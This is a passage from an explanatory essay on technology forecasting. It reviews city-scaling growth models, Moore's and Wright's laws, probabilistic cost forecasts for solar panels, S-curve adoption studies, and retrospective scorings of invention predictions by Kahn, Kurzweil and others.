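Cities therefore resemble animals in their use of infrastructure but not in their production of wealth and ideas. To see what this implies for growth, Bettencourt and his colleagues assumed that a city spends part of its output on upkeep, at a cost of R per person, and the rest on growing, at a cost of E for each additional person. This gives

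dN/dt = (Y₀/E)·Nᵝ − (R/E)·N.

If β is below 1, upkeep eventually catches up with output and the population levels off. If β is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If β is above 1 and output starts above upkeep, the surplus grows faster than the population, and the population reaches infinity at a finite date.

Suppose we ignore upkeep and start with a city that grows by 2 per cent a year. The infinite population is then 1/(0.02 × (β − 1)) years away:

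| β | Years until the formula reaches infinity |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | never |
| 1.05 | 1,000 |
| 1.15 | 333 |
| 1.27 | 185 |

No city can follow the equation that far, because it would run out of resources first. Bettencourt and his colleagues argued that a major innovation can reset the constants and start a new cycle of growth, which postpones the crisis. But the time to the next singularity is proportional to 1/Nᵝ⁻¹, so a larger city has less time. With β = 1.15, a city that has grown tenfold has 29 per cent less time than before. They concluded that cities must innovate ever faster to keep growing.

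The equation alone doesn't show that innovation must speed up. That conclusion also needs an assumption about how innovations change the constants. The time remaining depends only on the present population and the constants, so an innovation that left the constants unchanged would not postpone the singularity. One that raised output per person by increasing Y₀ would bring it closer. To postpone it, an innovation has to slow the growth, for instance by raising the cost of each additional resident. If innovations cut Y₀/E by more than 29 per cent each time the population grew tenfold, the cycles would get longer.

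Statisticians have also questioned the exponents. In 2011 Cosma Shalizi pointed out that the formula seems to fit better than it does when it is applied to cities' total output. Suppose output per person typically varied by 25 per cent between cities and was unrelated to their size. Population would still account for about 95 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of total output, because city populations vary so much more than output per person. When Shalizi looked at output per person instead, size accounted for relatively little of the variation, and a logarithmic curve fitted as well as a power law. He attributed the remaining advantage of large American cities to industries such as finance, which tend to concentrate there.

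The exponent can also depend on how a city's boundaries are drawn. In 2015 Elsa Arcaute and her colleagues drew the boundaries of cities in England and Wales in thousands of ways, using population density and commuting. Most totals grew in proportion to population, and where they didn't, the exponent varied considerably with the boundaries. Jorge Leitão and three co-authors reported in 2016 that the conclusion about whether β differs from 1 often depends on how statisticians model the random variation between cities. Lowering β from 1.05 to 1.00 changes the forecast from a singularity in a thousand years to no singularity.

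Even an undisputed exponent would describe differences between cities at one time, while the growth equation depends on how a single city changes as it grows, which can be different. In 2018 Jules Depersin and Marc Barthelemy reported that traffic delays in 101 American cities, tracked over about three decades, did not follow the curve fitted to all the cities together when each city was examined individually. Two cities that reached the same population could have quite different delays, depending on how they had grown to that size.

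### What carries over from one system to another

West had already used a growth equation of the same form, with an exponent of 3/4, to explain why animals stop growing. It was reasonable to try it on cities, and doing so produced a testable hypothesis. But the equation's prediction depends on the exponent, which had to be measured for cities rather than taken from biology. West and his colleagues predicted explosive growth from the exponent they measured, but would have predicted that cities level off if they had used the one for animals.

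The bacteria are a reason to check whether a technology's performance is more regular than its design, and Music Lab is a reason to forecast a whole market separately from the firms in it. But we can't use either to estimate how fast batteries will improve, and we can't convert the 31,000 generations before citrate use evolved into years of research. Those estimates have to come from records of the technology itself.

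## How accurately past trends forecast cost and adoption

The most direct evidence about how fast a technology will improve is its own record of costs and sales. Researchers have tested forecasts from such records on dozens of technologies, usually with backtests. In a backtest, they pick a past year, make a forecast using only the data up to that year, and compare the forecast with what happened.

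### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's observation was about transistors, but forecasters now use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

p = p₀·exp(−at),

where p is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit after t years, p₀ is the cost at the start and a is the rate of decline. An older rule comes from Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer who studied the cost of aeroplanes in 1936. Under Wright's law, cost depends on x, the total number of units that manufacturers have made so far:

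p = B·x⁻ʷ,

where B and w are constants. This is the pattern that McNerney and his colleagues derived from their model of linked components. With w = 1/3, cost falls by 21 per cent at each doubling of x.

The choice between these laws matters for policy. If cost depends only on time, a government that wants cheap solar panels can wait for them. If cost depends on production, the government can lower the cost sooner by buying panels while they are still expensive.

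*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) backtested six forecasting formulas on 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals and beer, using 10 to 39 years of cost and production data for each. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula based only on the current year's production was less accurate a few years ahead, which suggests that accumulated experience lowers costs, in addition to the effect of factory size.

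The two laws were almost equally accurate. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Beer, for example, was easy to forecast. Wright's law also had an advantage that it would lack in practice. It predicts cost from the level of production rather than the year, and the backtest could use the actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would have had to predict.

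Devendra Sahal had explained in 1979 why the two laws are hard to tell apart. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially, so that x = x₀·exp(gt). Then t = ln(x/x₀)/g, and putting this into Moore's law gives

p = p₀·(x/x₀)⁻ʷ, with w = a/g.

Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production grew roughly exponentially for almost every technology. They also found that the measured values of w, the exponent in Wright's law, were close to a/g, where a is the rate at which costs fall and g is the rate at which cumulative production grows. For example, if costs fall at a rate of 0.10 a year while cumulative production grows at 0.30, Moore's law and Wright's law both fit perfectly, with w = 1/3.

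The forecasts from Moore's law and Wright's law differ only when production departs from its trend. If the growth of cumulative production slowed from 0.30 to 0.10 a year, after ten years Moore's law would put the cost at 37 per cent of its present level and Wright's law at 72 per cent. The database contained few cases in which production fell substantially, so it could not provide a strong test of one law against the other.

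The study is also relevant to Kurzweil's view that information technology is special. Computer hardware improved faster than the other products in the data, but its improvement followed a similarly shaped curve, since the same formulas fitted chemicals and beer about as well.

### A range instead of a single number

A planner who expects solar panels to halve in price also needs to know how likely it is that they won't. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, therefore made distributional forecasts, which give probabilities for a range of outcomes. They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

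yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ.

Each year the log cost changes by the same average amount μ, which is negative for an improving technology, plus a random shock nₜ of typical size K. If K = 0.15, the cost after one year is typically about 15 per cent above or below what the average change alone would give.

A random walk differs from the straight line that Nagy and his co-authors fitted to the data in how a surprise affects the forecast. A straight-line forecast assumes that the cost will return to the line, so when an expensive spell left solar power above its long-run trend, the forecast for the following year was a sudden drop. In a random walk, the shock is permanent, and the forecast starts from the latest price. Solar prices did fall quickly after 2008, which favoured the straight line in that case, but the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially for a few years ahead.

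The forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. There are two sources of error:

- New shocks add up. If they are independent, τ of them have a total variance of K²τ.
- The estimate of μ is itself off, with a variance of K²/m. The forecaster repeats this error every year, so after τ years it contributes τ²·K²/m.

The variance of the forecast error is therefore K²(τ + τ²/m). With K = 0.15, 20 years of data and a forecast ten years ahead, this is 0.0225 × (10 + 5) = 0.34, so the standard deviation is 0.58. Since y is a logarithm, 0.58 corresponds to a factor of about 1.8. If the central forecast is one dollar, the cost has roughly a two-thirds chance of being between 56 cents and $1.79. The true range is slightly wider, because forecasters also have to estimate K.

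When Farmer and Lafond compared this formula with real forecasts, the squared errors were about twice as large as it implied. They concluded that shocks are correlated from one year to the next. A shortage of purified silicon, for example, can push up the price of solar panels for two years running. In their corrected model, each year's change includes a fraction θ of the previous year's shock. They found that θ = 0.63 matched the errors well. For K = 0.15 and 20 years of data, the correction has this effect on the typical error:

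| Years ahead | Independent shocks | Correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 1.17 | factor of 1.17 |
| 5 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| 10 | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| 20 | 2.58 | 3.61 |

Farmer and Lafond chose the value of θ in this correction to fit the forecast errors. It is higher than the estimates from the cost records themselves, which average only about 0.25. The higher value may be making up for something the model leaves out, such as changes in a technology's long-run rate of improvement. They acknowledge that their records are too short to show whether the model is correct.

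Its forecasts were still impressive for such a simple method. Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of prices. After scaling each error by the technology's volatility and the length of the forecast, they found that the errors followed almost exactly the distribution they had predicted. Progress was slightly slower than forecast at long horizons, but the difference was not statistically significant for the first 11 years. Because forecasts made a year apart share most of their data, the 6,391 forecasts contain much less information than the same number of independent ones would. To allow for this, they ran the same test on artificial records generated by their model and found that the real errors were consistent with it.

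Forecasts became more accurate as they used more past data, up to 16 yearly changes, the most that enough of the records covered. If rates of improvement had often changed, older data would have been misleading and shorter records would have produced better forecasts. Technologies that improved faster were also more volatile. Transistor prices fell at a rate of 0.50 a year with a volatility (K) of 0.24, while American milk prices fell at a rate of 0.02 with a K of 0.02.

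### The forecast for solar panels

Farmer and Lafond applied the model to solar panels, which cost 82 cents a watt in 2013. They estimated a decline of 0.10 a year and a K of 0.15 from 33 yearly changes. They gave about a 5 per cent chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

For 2024, the forecast's formula gives a central price of 27 cents a watt in 2013 dollars, with a 95 per cent range from about 6 cents to $1.25. By 2024, solar panels were selling for roughly 10 to 30 cents a watt, depending on the country, or about 7 to 22 cents in 2013 dollars. These prices were within the forecast range, but the range was so wide that this is only a weak test of the formula.

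A cost forecast with a wide range can still support a decision. Farmer and Lafond compared solar with a hypothetical rival that cost a third as much in 2013 and, like coal, had no long-run cost trend. In their central forecast, solar matches the rival's cost after 11 years. If the rival's cost stayed constant, solar would have a 72 per cent chance of being cheaper by 2030. An investor could act on that probability without knowing either technology's price to within a factor of two.

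### Where the curve will level off

Adoption has a ceiling, which makes it harder to forecast than cost in one respect. The S-curve is the most common shape in the studies covered by *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extending trends. Early data contain little information about the ceiling of a logistic curve, and *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), an Oxford thesis, found that estimates of the ceiling are usually too low.

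Wagenvoort generated 10,000 artificial adoption records from a logistic curve whose ceiling was known, added random noise and fitted new curves to the early years. One method used the quantity ln(Y/(L − Y)), which rises in a straight line when adoption Y follows a logistic curve with ceiling L. This method suited the type of noise in the data. The other was ordinary curve fitting, which did not. When adoption had reached 5 per cent of the true ceiling, the estimates were as follows:

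| Method | Median estimate of the ceiling | Middle half of the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 40% of the true value | 20% to 55% |
| Ordinary curve fitting | 70% | 20% to 2,000% |

The bias lasted until adoption reached 30 to 40 per cent of the ceiling. But estimates of the growth rate were about right from the start, because it can be read from the steepness of the early curve. Forecasts therefore followed the true curve at first, then fell below it once adoption passed about 20 per cent of the ceiling. Wagenvoort offers this as a statistical basis for Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The same pattern could also help explain why official projections of solar and wind power have so often been too low.

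A forecaster can correct the bias by simulating many curves with the same growth rate and noise, measuring how much their ceilings are underestimated, and adjusting the real estimate accordingly. When growth had reached 5 per cent of the ceiling, this correction made the median estimate about right, and half the estimates fell between 60 and 125 per cent of the true value. But the correction works poorly on noisy data. The solar record is about five times as noisy as these simulations, so Wagenvoort treats the corrected solar projection as an illustration of the method.

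### One curve for 120 technologies

Another way to deal with missing information about a ceiling is to borrow it from older technologies. Wagenvoort and three co-authors started with 1,362 records and selected 120 technologies that had finished most of their growth, from canals to mobile phones. They fitted a slightly lopsided S-curve, in which the growth rate is

k(1 − (Y/L)^β),

where k is the initial growth rate. With β = 1 this is the logistic curve. They chose β = 2/3 for every technology, which makes growth slow down earlier. At half the ceiling, a technology grows at 37 per cent of its initial rate, compared with 50 per cent on the logistic curve.

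Researchers rescaled 120 histories of technological growth to have the same ceiling, starting rate and timing. The histories then nearly coincided, and a single curve accounted for 93 per cent of the variation. The researchers call the shape of technological growth remarkably universal.

Part of this agreement comes from how they prepared the data. They excluded technologies that had not reached 80 per cent of their estimated ceiling, required a complete S-curve and removed any later decline. They also rescaled each record using a ceiling, growth rate and date fitted to that whole record. Records that pass these steps are bound to look somewhat alike. The result helps forecasters choose between kinds of S-curve, but it doesn't show that a new technology will follow one. *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* (Tankwa, 2026) recommends treating S-curves as regularities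 in the data rather than as causal mechanisms or universal laws.

The same selection affects a finding that seems to support Kurzweil. Among the 120 technologies, the more recent ones spread faster, and the rate rose roughly exponentially over time. But a recent technology could enter the sample only if it had finished most of its growth, which excludes slow technologies from the 1990s that are still spreading. Slow ones from the 1800s have had time to finish.

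The backtests are stronger evidence than the fit. Of the 120 technologies, 68 had enough data for a forecast when they reached 5 per cent of their eventual ceiling. The median error was less than a factor of two even for forecasts decades ahead. That is a good result, although a median gives little indication of the worst errors. The curve with β = 2/3 did better than the logistic and avoided the strong downward bias of the Gompertz curve, another popular S-curve.

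The ranges around these forecasts were too narrow, so Wagenvoort widened them by an amount calculated from the same 120 technologies. The test of the final ranges is therefore not fully independent, though leaving out any single technology made almost no difference. The values of β and of the correlation between shocks also came from the complete records, which no forecaster would have had at the time.

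In another test, Wagenvoort gave the method each technology's ceiling in advance and used it to forecast when adoption would reach half of that level. The median forecast was about eight years too late when the data stopped at 2.5 per cent of the ceiling, and less than two years too late when they stopped at 10 per cent. Ranges meant to include the actual year 68 per cent of the time did so only 33 per cent of the time, or 55 per cent after widening. Some uncertainty about timing therefore remains even when the forecaster knows the ceiling.

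### Nuclear power and moving ceilings

Forecasts based on smooth curves can be far off, as nuclear power shows. Applied to data up to 1974, when nuclear generation was growing rapidly, Wagenvoort's method gives a median forecast of about 11 trillion kilowatt-hours of useful energy in 2024. The actual figure was about 2.5 trillion, near the bottom of the 95 per cent range. A government that had planned around the median would have expected more than four times as much nuclear power as it got. A forecast from 1984, when growth had already slowed, was much closer.

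Wagenvoort attributes the slowdown to accidents and the regulations that followed, beginning with Three Mile Island in 1979. Accidents cannot be the whole explanation, because American utilities placed their last order for a new reactor in 1978, a year before the accident, and did not order another for decades. Rising costs and weaker growth in electricity demand had already made reactors less attractive. The 1974 record of nuclear generation showed none of this, because reactors ordered years before were still being finished.

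The method's thirty-year forecasts for natural gas and hydropower were instead too low, and actual output rose above the forecast range. Both sources' shares of the world's energy had nearly stopped growing, but total energy use kept growing by about 2 per cent a year, which raised the ceilings on their output. When Wagenvoort let the ceiling grow at that rate, the median forecasts came close to actual output. The same assumption would have been wrong for nuclear power, whose output later fell. A forecaster must decide whether the ceiling is fixed or growing, and the early part of the curve provides little evidence for either.

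### Solar power in 2050

Wagenvoort's median forecast for solar power in 2050 is about 80 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, roughly as much useful energy as the world now consumes from all sources. Solar supplied 1.9 trillion in 2024. The forecast's 90 per cent range runs from 13 to 470 trillion, so the top is 36 times the bottom. In an August 2026 INET Oxford working paper, *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues narrowed the range to between 18 and 290 trillion, with a median of about 85 trillion.

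The range is so wide because solar power is still growing almost exponentially. The thesis estimates that it has reached between 0.3 and 14 per cent of its eventual ceiling. Wind power's growth has begun to slow, and its range for 2050 is only 4 to 17 trillion.

The upper part of the solar range depends on demand that may never exist. At 470 trillion kilowatt-hours, solar alone would supply about six times the useful energy people use today, and the model doesn't account for how they would use it, or for grids, storage or land. The lower end is more informative because even 13 trillion is nearly seven times the 2024 figure and exceeds the 7.7 trillion in the typical scenario collected by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. If the method is as reliable for solar as it was for older technologies, most of those scenarios include too little solar power.

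A backtest on solar gives the method some support. The 2024 figure was within the 95 per cent range of a forecast from 2010, though only just below the top. Solar has so far grown faster than the median forecast, but the data available in 2010 contained very little information about solar's ceiling.

### Trends against experts

Governments have relied on expert opinion more than on curves fitted to past data. Experts may know about a new factory or a coming law that past prices don't reveal, but they can also share the same mistaken assumptions or have a stake in the forecast. Farmer and Lafond note that, for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three.

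In 2021, Jing Meng and three co-authors compared expert surveys with models based on Moore's and Wright's laws by checking their forecasts of energy technology costs in 2019 against the actual costs. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* lists the six technologies as nuclear power, onshore wind, offshore wind, solar panels and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which use electricity to split water. The models did better overall, but both approaches underestimated progress for almost all the technologies.

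Six technologies are too few to establish how much better the models are, and most of the six benefited from unusually strong government support. An expert who correctly predicted that support might have beaten the trend in that period. Farmer and Lafond recommend using both kinds of forecast side by side. The main advantage of the models is that forecasters can measure the models' past errors and attach a tested range to the next forecast, which is rarely possible with an individual expert.

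### Technologies that left no record

All these databases overrepresent successful technologies. Nagy and his co-authors needed at least ten consecutive years of cost and production data, and few failed products leave such a record. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no significant decline, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and refined sugar. They made that choice using the full records, but a forecaster partway through the period would not always have known which technologies would keep improving.

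Counting only successful technologies could make adoption forecasts look much more accurate than they are. Suppose half of all promising technologies succeed, and a method gets within a factor of two for 60 per cent of those. If it always fails for the others, because it forecasts growth for products that people abandon, its real success rate is 30 per cent, but a database of successes will show 60 per cent. Wagenvoort repeated the analysis on a less selective set of 154 technologies and got similar results, but that set still omits products that disappeared before anyone counted them. The problem is less serious for solar panels, which have already survived, than for a technology that has been on sale for five years.

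### Does production lower costs?

A trend can be a good basis for a forecast without showing what would happen if somebody changed it. Wright's law is usually taken to mean that manufacturers learn by producing, but lower prices also increase production because people buy more. The American economist William Nordhaus argued in 2014 that researchers therefore tend to overestimate learning, and that they can't easily separate it from progress that would have happened anyway.

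The steady growth in production that makes Moore's law and Wright's law look alike also makes it hard to tell how much of a fall in cost comes from learning and how much from the passage of time. Suppose costs fall at a rate h as time passes, and also fall through learning with an exponent b. If cumulative production grows at 0.30 a year and costs fall at 0.10, we know only that h + 0.30b = 0.10. The data fit equally well if there is no learning (h = 0.10, b = 0), if learning explains the whole fall (h = 0, b = 1/3), or if it explains half (h = 0.05, b = 1/6). Nagy and colleagues tested a formula of this type that Nordhaus had proposed. It fitted past data well but gave large and erratic forecast errors, as one would expect if the data cannot separate the two effects.

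To separate the effect of experience on costs from the effect of time, researchers need a case where production changed for reasons unrelated to cost. François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer found one in the Second World War. The American government ordered aircraft, ships and weapons for the war, not because they had become cheap, and production rose and fell too abruptly to follow a steady trend. In a 2022 study, they attributed the fall in costs about equally to growing experience and the passage of time. If the same were true of solar panels, government purchases would speed up the fall in cost only about half as much as a simple reading of Wright's law implies. But wartime factories differ from solar factories in many ways, so the share due to experience could be quite different.

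### Before the first price

These methods all start from a technology's latest price or level of use and a record of how it has changed, so none of them works for a technology that doesn't exist yet. In 1950 nobody could have applied Moore's law to solar panels, because the first practical solar cell appeared in 1954. The shortest records in these backtests covered about six years.

Forecasters can sometimes avoid this problem by measuring a service instead of a product. The price of an hour of bright light fell as people moved from candles to gas and then to electric lamps. A forecaster in 1850 could have extended that trend without predicting the light bulb. But this works only for services that people already buy, and in 1850 there were no past prices for air travel from which to extend a trend.

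## How forecasts of new inventions and their dates have turned out

People have published long lists of future inventions with expected dates, even without past prices to extrapolate from. Many of those dates have passed, and researchers have checked how many of the forecasts came true. They report success rates from about a quarter to nearly nine-tenths, partly because they define success differently.

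### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate every item. The scale ran from 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true, through 3 for "not yet", to 5 for one that left the judge wondering what the forecasters were thinking (Muehlhauser, 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*). About 45 per cent of the forecasts passed, meaning that their average rating was 2 or lower.

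The judges gave their highest ratings to forecasts such as the widespread use of computers in business and television broadcasts from satellites to homes. They gave their lowest ratings to forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, but in every other field fewer than half were.

The British economist John Kay reached a similar conclusion without a panel. In *The future is not what it used to be*, Kay (1998) points out that someone who extended the trends of 1966 in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more change than occurred, and would have expected too little only in electronics. He adds that some of the expected inventions that never appeared, such as automated grocery stores, were feasible but unwanted.

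Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these opinions. This is ambiguous, but Muehlhauser found a clue in a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, to which they gave odds of between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1. Odds of 5 to 1 are a probability of 83 per cent, so they must have thought the first hundred innovations even more likely.

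### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report a much better result. The two US Army Research Laboratory researchers collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from works of the 1990s, including an adventure novel by an intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged a forecast true if anyone in the world had a system that had passed its final tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. The judges could give partial marks, and the average score was 76 per cent.

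Kott and Perconti found that 73 per cent of the forecasts were more than half true and 81 per cent were at least half true. They also asked whether each forecast had at least pointed to a line of research that was still active and promising, and 89 per cent had.

Some of the forecasts were easy, such as that armies would use computers widely on the battlefield and that tanks would be no lighter than in the 1990s. The 1991 novel featured scout drones, which American forces were already using over Iraq that year. The study also does not penalize forecasters for technologies they missed. Kott and Perconti consider this a more serious limitation than the vagueness of the forecasts, since an army can lose a war to a weapon it failed to foresee.

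Like Albright, they found that information technology was easier to forecast. Forecasts about sensors, communications and electronic warfare averaged 87 per cent, against 65 per cent for weapons, vehicles and protection. Part of this gap comes from how they built the list. The list includes a forecast that aircraft would carry powerful lasers and another that neither aircraft nor ground vehicles would have laser weapons, and a similar pair about electromagnetic guns. At most two of these four could be right, and all four belong to a group of only nine forecasts, which averaged 50 per cent. But without that group, forecasts about weapons, vehicles and protection still average only about 69 per cent.

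Albright attributes this to the sustained trends that computers and communications were already following in 1967. A fast trend also reduces the effect of a forecaster's other mistakes on the predicted date. Suppose a device needs ten times as much computing power as its forecaster thought. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, the device arrives about seven years late. If the device depends instead on a material that improves by 3 per cent a year, a tenfold mistake delays it by 78 years.

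### On time or eventually

Neither of these studies tested whether an invention arrived near a particular date, since a forecast of a device for 2020 passed even if the device appeared in 2001. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied a stricter rule. The predicted and actual years could differ by at most 30 per cent of the forecast's length, so a 1970 forecast for 2000 passed if the event came between 1991 and 2009. If the forecasters gave a range of years, the event had to fall inside it.

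Mullins collected 761 forecasts from 16 documents, each looking ten or more years ahead, on subjects from spacecraft to population. He could determine the outcomes of 435. About a third of these had succeeded, and the rate for technology forecasts was 37 per cent. Of 32 forecasts from *The Year 2000*, 12 had succeeded, a somewhat lower rate than Albright found, though the two studies drew different forecasts from the book.

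After removing 12 extreme cases, Mullins had 423 forecasts. At least 236 of the predicted events had happened at some time, but only 152 had happened within the allowed period. Forecasters were therefore considerably better at predicting what would happen than when it would happen.

Mullins also concludes that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, but this comparison covers only events that happened. A forecast of human hibernation by 2000 can't count as a timing error until it happens, so the count of forecasts that were too early omits most of the other 187.

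Evidence on whether longer-range forecasts are less accurate is mixed. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that shorter forecasts were more accurate. Kott and Perconti put the accuracy at 38 or 39 per cent for forecasts of up to ten years and 14 per cent for longer ones. Mullins, who also worked on that study, later found a success rate of about a third for each of three ranges: ten years, 11 to 20 years, and more than 20 years.

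A 30-year forecast had an allowed period of 18 years and a ten-year forecast only six, so equal success rates don't show that the longer forecasts were equally precise. Under Kott and Perconti's rule, looking further ahead can even make a forecast more likely to succeed. If an invention has a 3 per cent chance of appearing each year, it has a 26 per cent chance of existing within ten years and a 60 per cent chance within thirty. These studies contain no evidence of a date beyond which technology forecasts become worthless, but they also can't show how quickly precision declines.

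The two studies that Mullins worked on also had different results for experts. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. In Mullins's later sample, 19 of 58 forecasts from experts had come true at some time, compared with 52 of 78 from quantitative trends. But all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 report by RAND, an American research organization, so the poor result may be due to that report's subjects rather than to experts being worse forecasters in general.

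Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, looked at predictions by Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise improved accuracy slightly at best, and expertise in the particular subject didn't improve it at all. The forecasters also predicted the effects of technologies less accurately than the technologies themselves.

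### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil says nobody can foresee individual inventions, yet *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains scores of predictions about particular devices and habits. The researcher Stuart Armstrong divided the book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements for *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). Nine volunteers and a separate online group marked each statement as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports a later assessment that used 105 statements and 34 volunteers.

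| Predictions for | Judge | Judged true or weakly true |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil, in one count | 94% (102 of 108) |
| 2009 | Kurzweil, in another count | 86% (127 of 147) |
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% |
| 2009 | Online group | 30% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% |

Kurzweil had an interest in a high score, but the totals of 108, 147 and 172 show that he and the volunteers also divided the text differently. For example, he predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second true, which scores 50 per cent if the halves count as two predictions but zero if they count as one. Splitting can also lower a forecaster's score, since one wrong assumption may falsify four statements that depend on it.

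The volunteers unanimously judged five of the statements about 2019 false, all of them about lifelike contact with people through virtual reality or three-dimensional calls. The statement they rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue. Kurzweil also expected most teaching and most meetings to take place remotely. That was false in 2019 but much closer to the truth a year later, because of a pandemic rather than better technology.

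A commenter on Armstrong's post noted in 2020 that Kurzweil's predictions had been better on software than on hardware. Live captions and translation in conversation had arrived, though only in the previous few years, while computer chips made from carbon nanotubes showed no sign of arriving. The failed nanotube prediction doesn't count against Kurzweil's law, which doesn't depend on any one method, but it would have been more consistent for him to leave such predictions out.

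### One forecast under four rules

The RAND report predicted that between 1971 and 1991 people would be using a central data storage facility "with wide access for general or specialized information retrieval". Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* uses this as an example of vague wording, because "wide access" could mean thousands of people, or millions, or billions. (Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, also paid for Mullins's study.) Each reading gives a different date:

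| Meaning of "wide access" | When people had it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of professional users | Early 1970s, with databases such as Lexis for lawyers | Right |
| Millions of homes in one country | 1980s, with Minitel in France | Right |
| Most people in rich countries | About 2005, with the internet | Wrong |
| Most people in the world | About 2018, with the internet | Wrong |

A strict judge could also reasonably reject the last two rows because the internet is not a central facility. A more lenient judge could reasonably reply that a forecaster in 1964 who expected ordinary people to look things up on distant computers had understood the most important point. A planner deciding when to close a reference library would care mainly about the date.

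Even when forecasts are perfectly worded, their success rate means little unless we know how hard they were. Suppose two equally skilled forecasters each get 95 per cent of easy questions and 10 per cent of hard ones right. If one answers 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones, he will score 61 per cent, while the other, answering 40 easy and 60 hard, will score 44 per cent.

Researchers can correct for this by putting the same questions to other people when the forecasts are made, but hardly anyone has. Kott and Perconti mention a 1981 exercise in which forecasters predicted whether each of 18 developments in mental health care would happen by 2011. They got 13 right, or 72 per cent. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty, and a well-read person with no special training might do so quite often.

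Mullins estimated that random guessing would succeed 21 per cent of the time, assuming that guesses and events were both spread evenly over several decades. Open Philanthropy doesn't find this comparison convincing, and guessing that way seems unrealistic. The results also don't support Mullins's claim that every method beat guessing. The statistical test could only have shown that a method was worse than guessing, and the experts' success rate was 17 per cent, below the benchmark.

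Open Philanthropy adds that long-range forecasters rarely state how confident they are, and have little reason to be careful if nobody plans to check. The forecasts people remember are also an unrepresentative sample. In 2014 newspapers praised Isaac Asimov for predictions he made in 1964, but Kott and Perconti know of no systematic count of how many were right. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has set a better example. In 2018 he published tables of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel up to 2050, and in *Predictions Scorecard* (Brooks, 2019) he began marking them publicly every January. He marks them himself, but anyone can compare his verdicts with the original wording.

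### Calling possible things impossible

Lists of predicted inventions leave out forecasts that something will never work. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke described two errors that lead people to make such forecasts. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has the necessary facts but won't accept the conclusion they support. In a failure of imagination, a decisive fact is still unknown, and the forecaster doesn't allow for it.

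Clarke's examples of failed nerve include Richard Woolley, who dismissed space travel as "utter bilge" in 1956 on becoming Britain's Astronomer Royal. Tsiolkovsky's calculations were half a century old by then, and the first satellite was launched the next year. For failed imagination, Clarke chose Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus but in 1933 called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". Rutherford was right that firing particles at atoms used far more energy than it released, because most of the particles missed. But in 1938 chemists discovered that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, and the split nucleus turned out to release more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. The first nuclear reactor ran in Chicago in 1942.

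Gwern Branwen's essay *Technology Forecasting: The Garden of Forking Paths* argues that showing one design fails does not rule out an invention, because an inventor needs only one design that works. If there are ten independent routes to an invention, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 per cent. Someone who examines the routes one at a time could therefore be right to expect each to fail but wrong to conclude that the invention won't happen.

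This asymmetry is weaker than it looks. The routes to an invention may share an obstacle, as all designs for a quantum copying machine do. Forecasters who can't see all the routes probably can't see all the obstacles either. Like Drexler's method, the asymmetry also gives no information about dates.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimate a 0.4 per cent chance that machines will be able to do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labour by 2043. They list ten things that would all have to happen, including finding the right algorithms (60 per cent), bringing the running cost below $25 an hour (16 per cent) and avoiding disruption by war (70 per cent). Their estimate is the product of the ten probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

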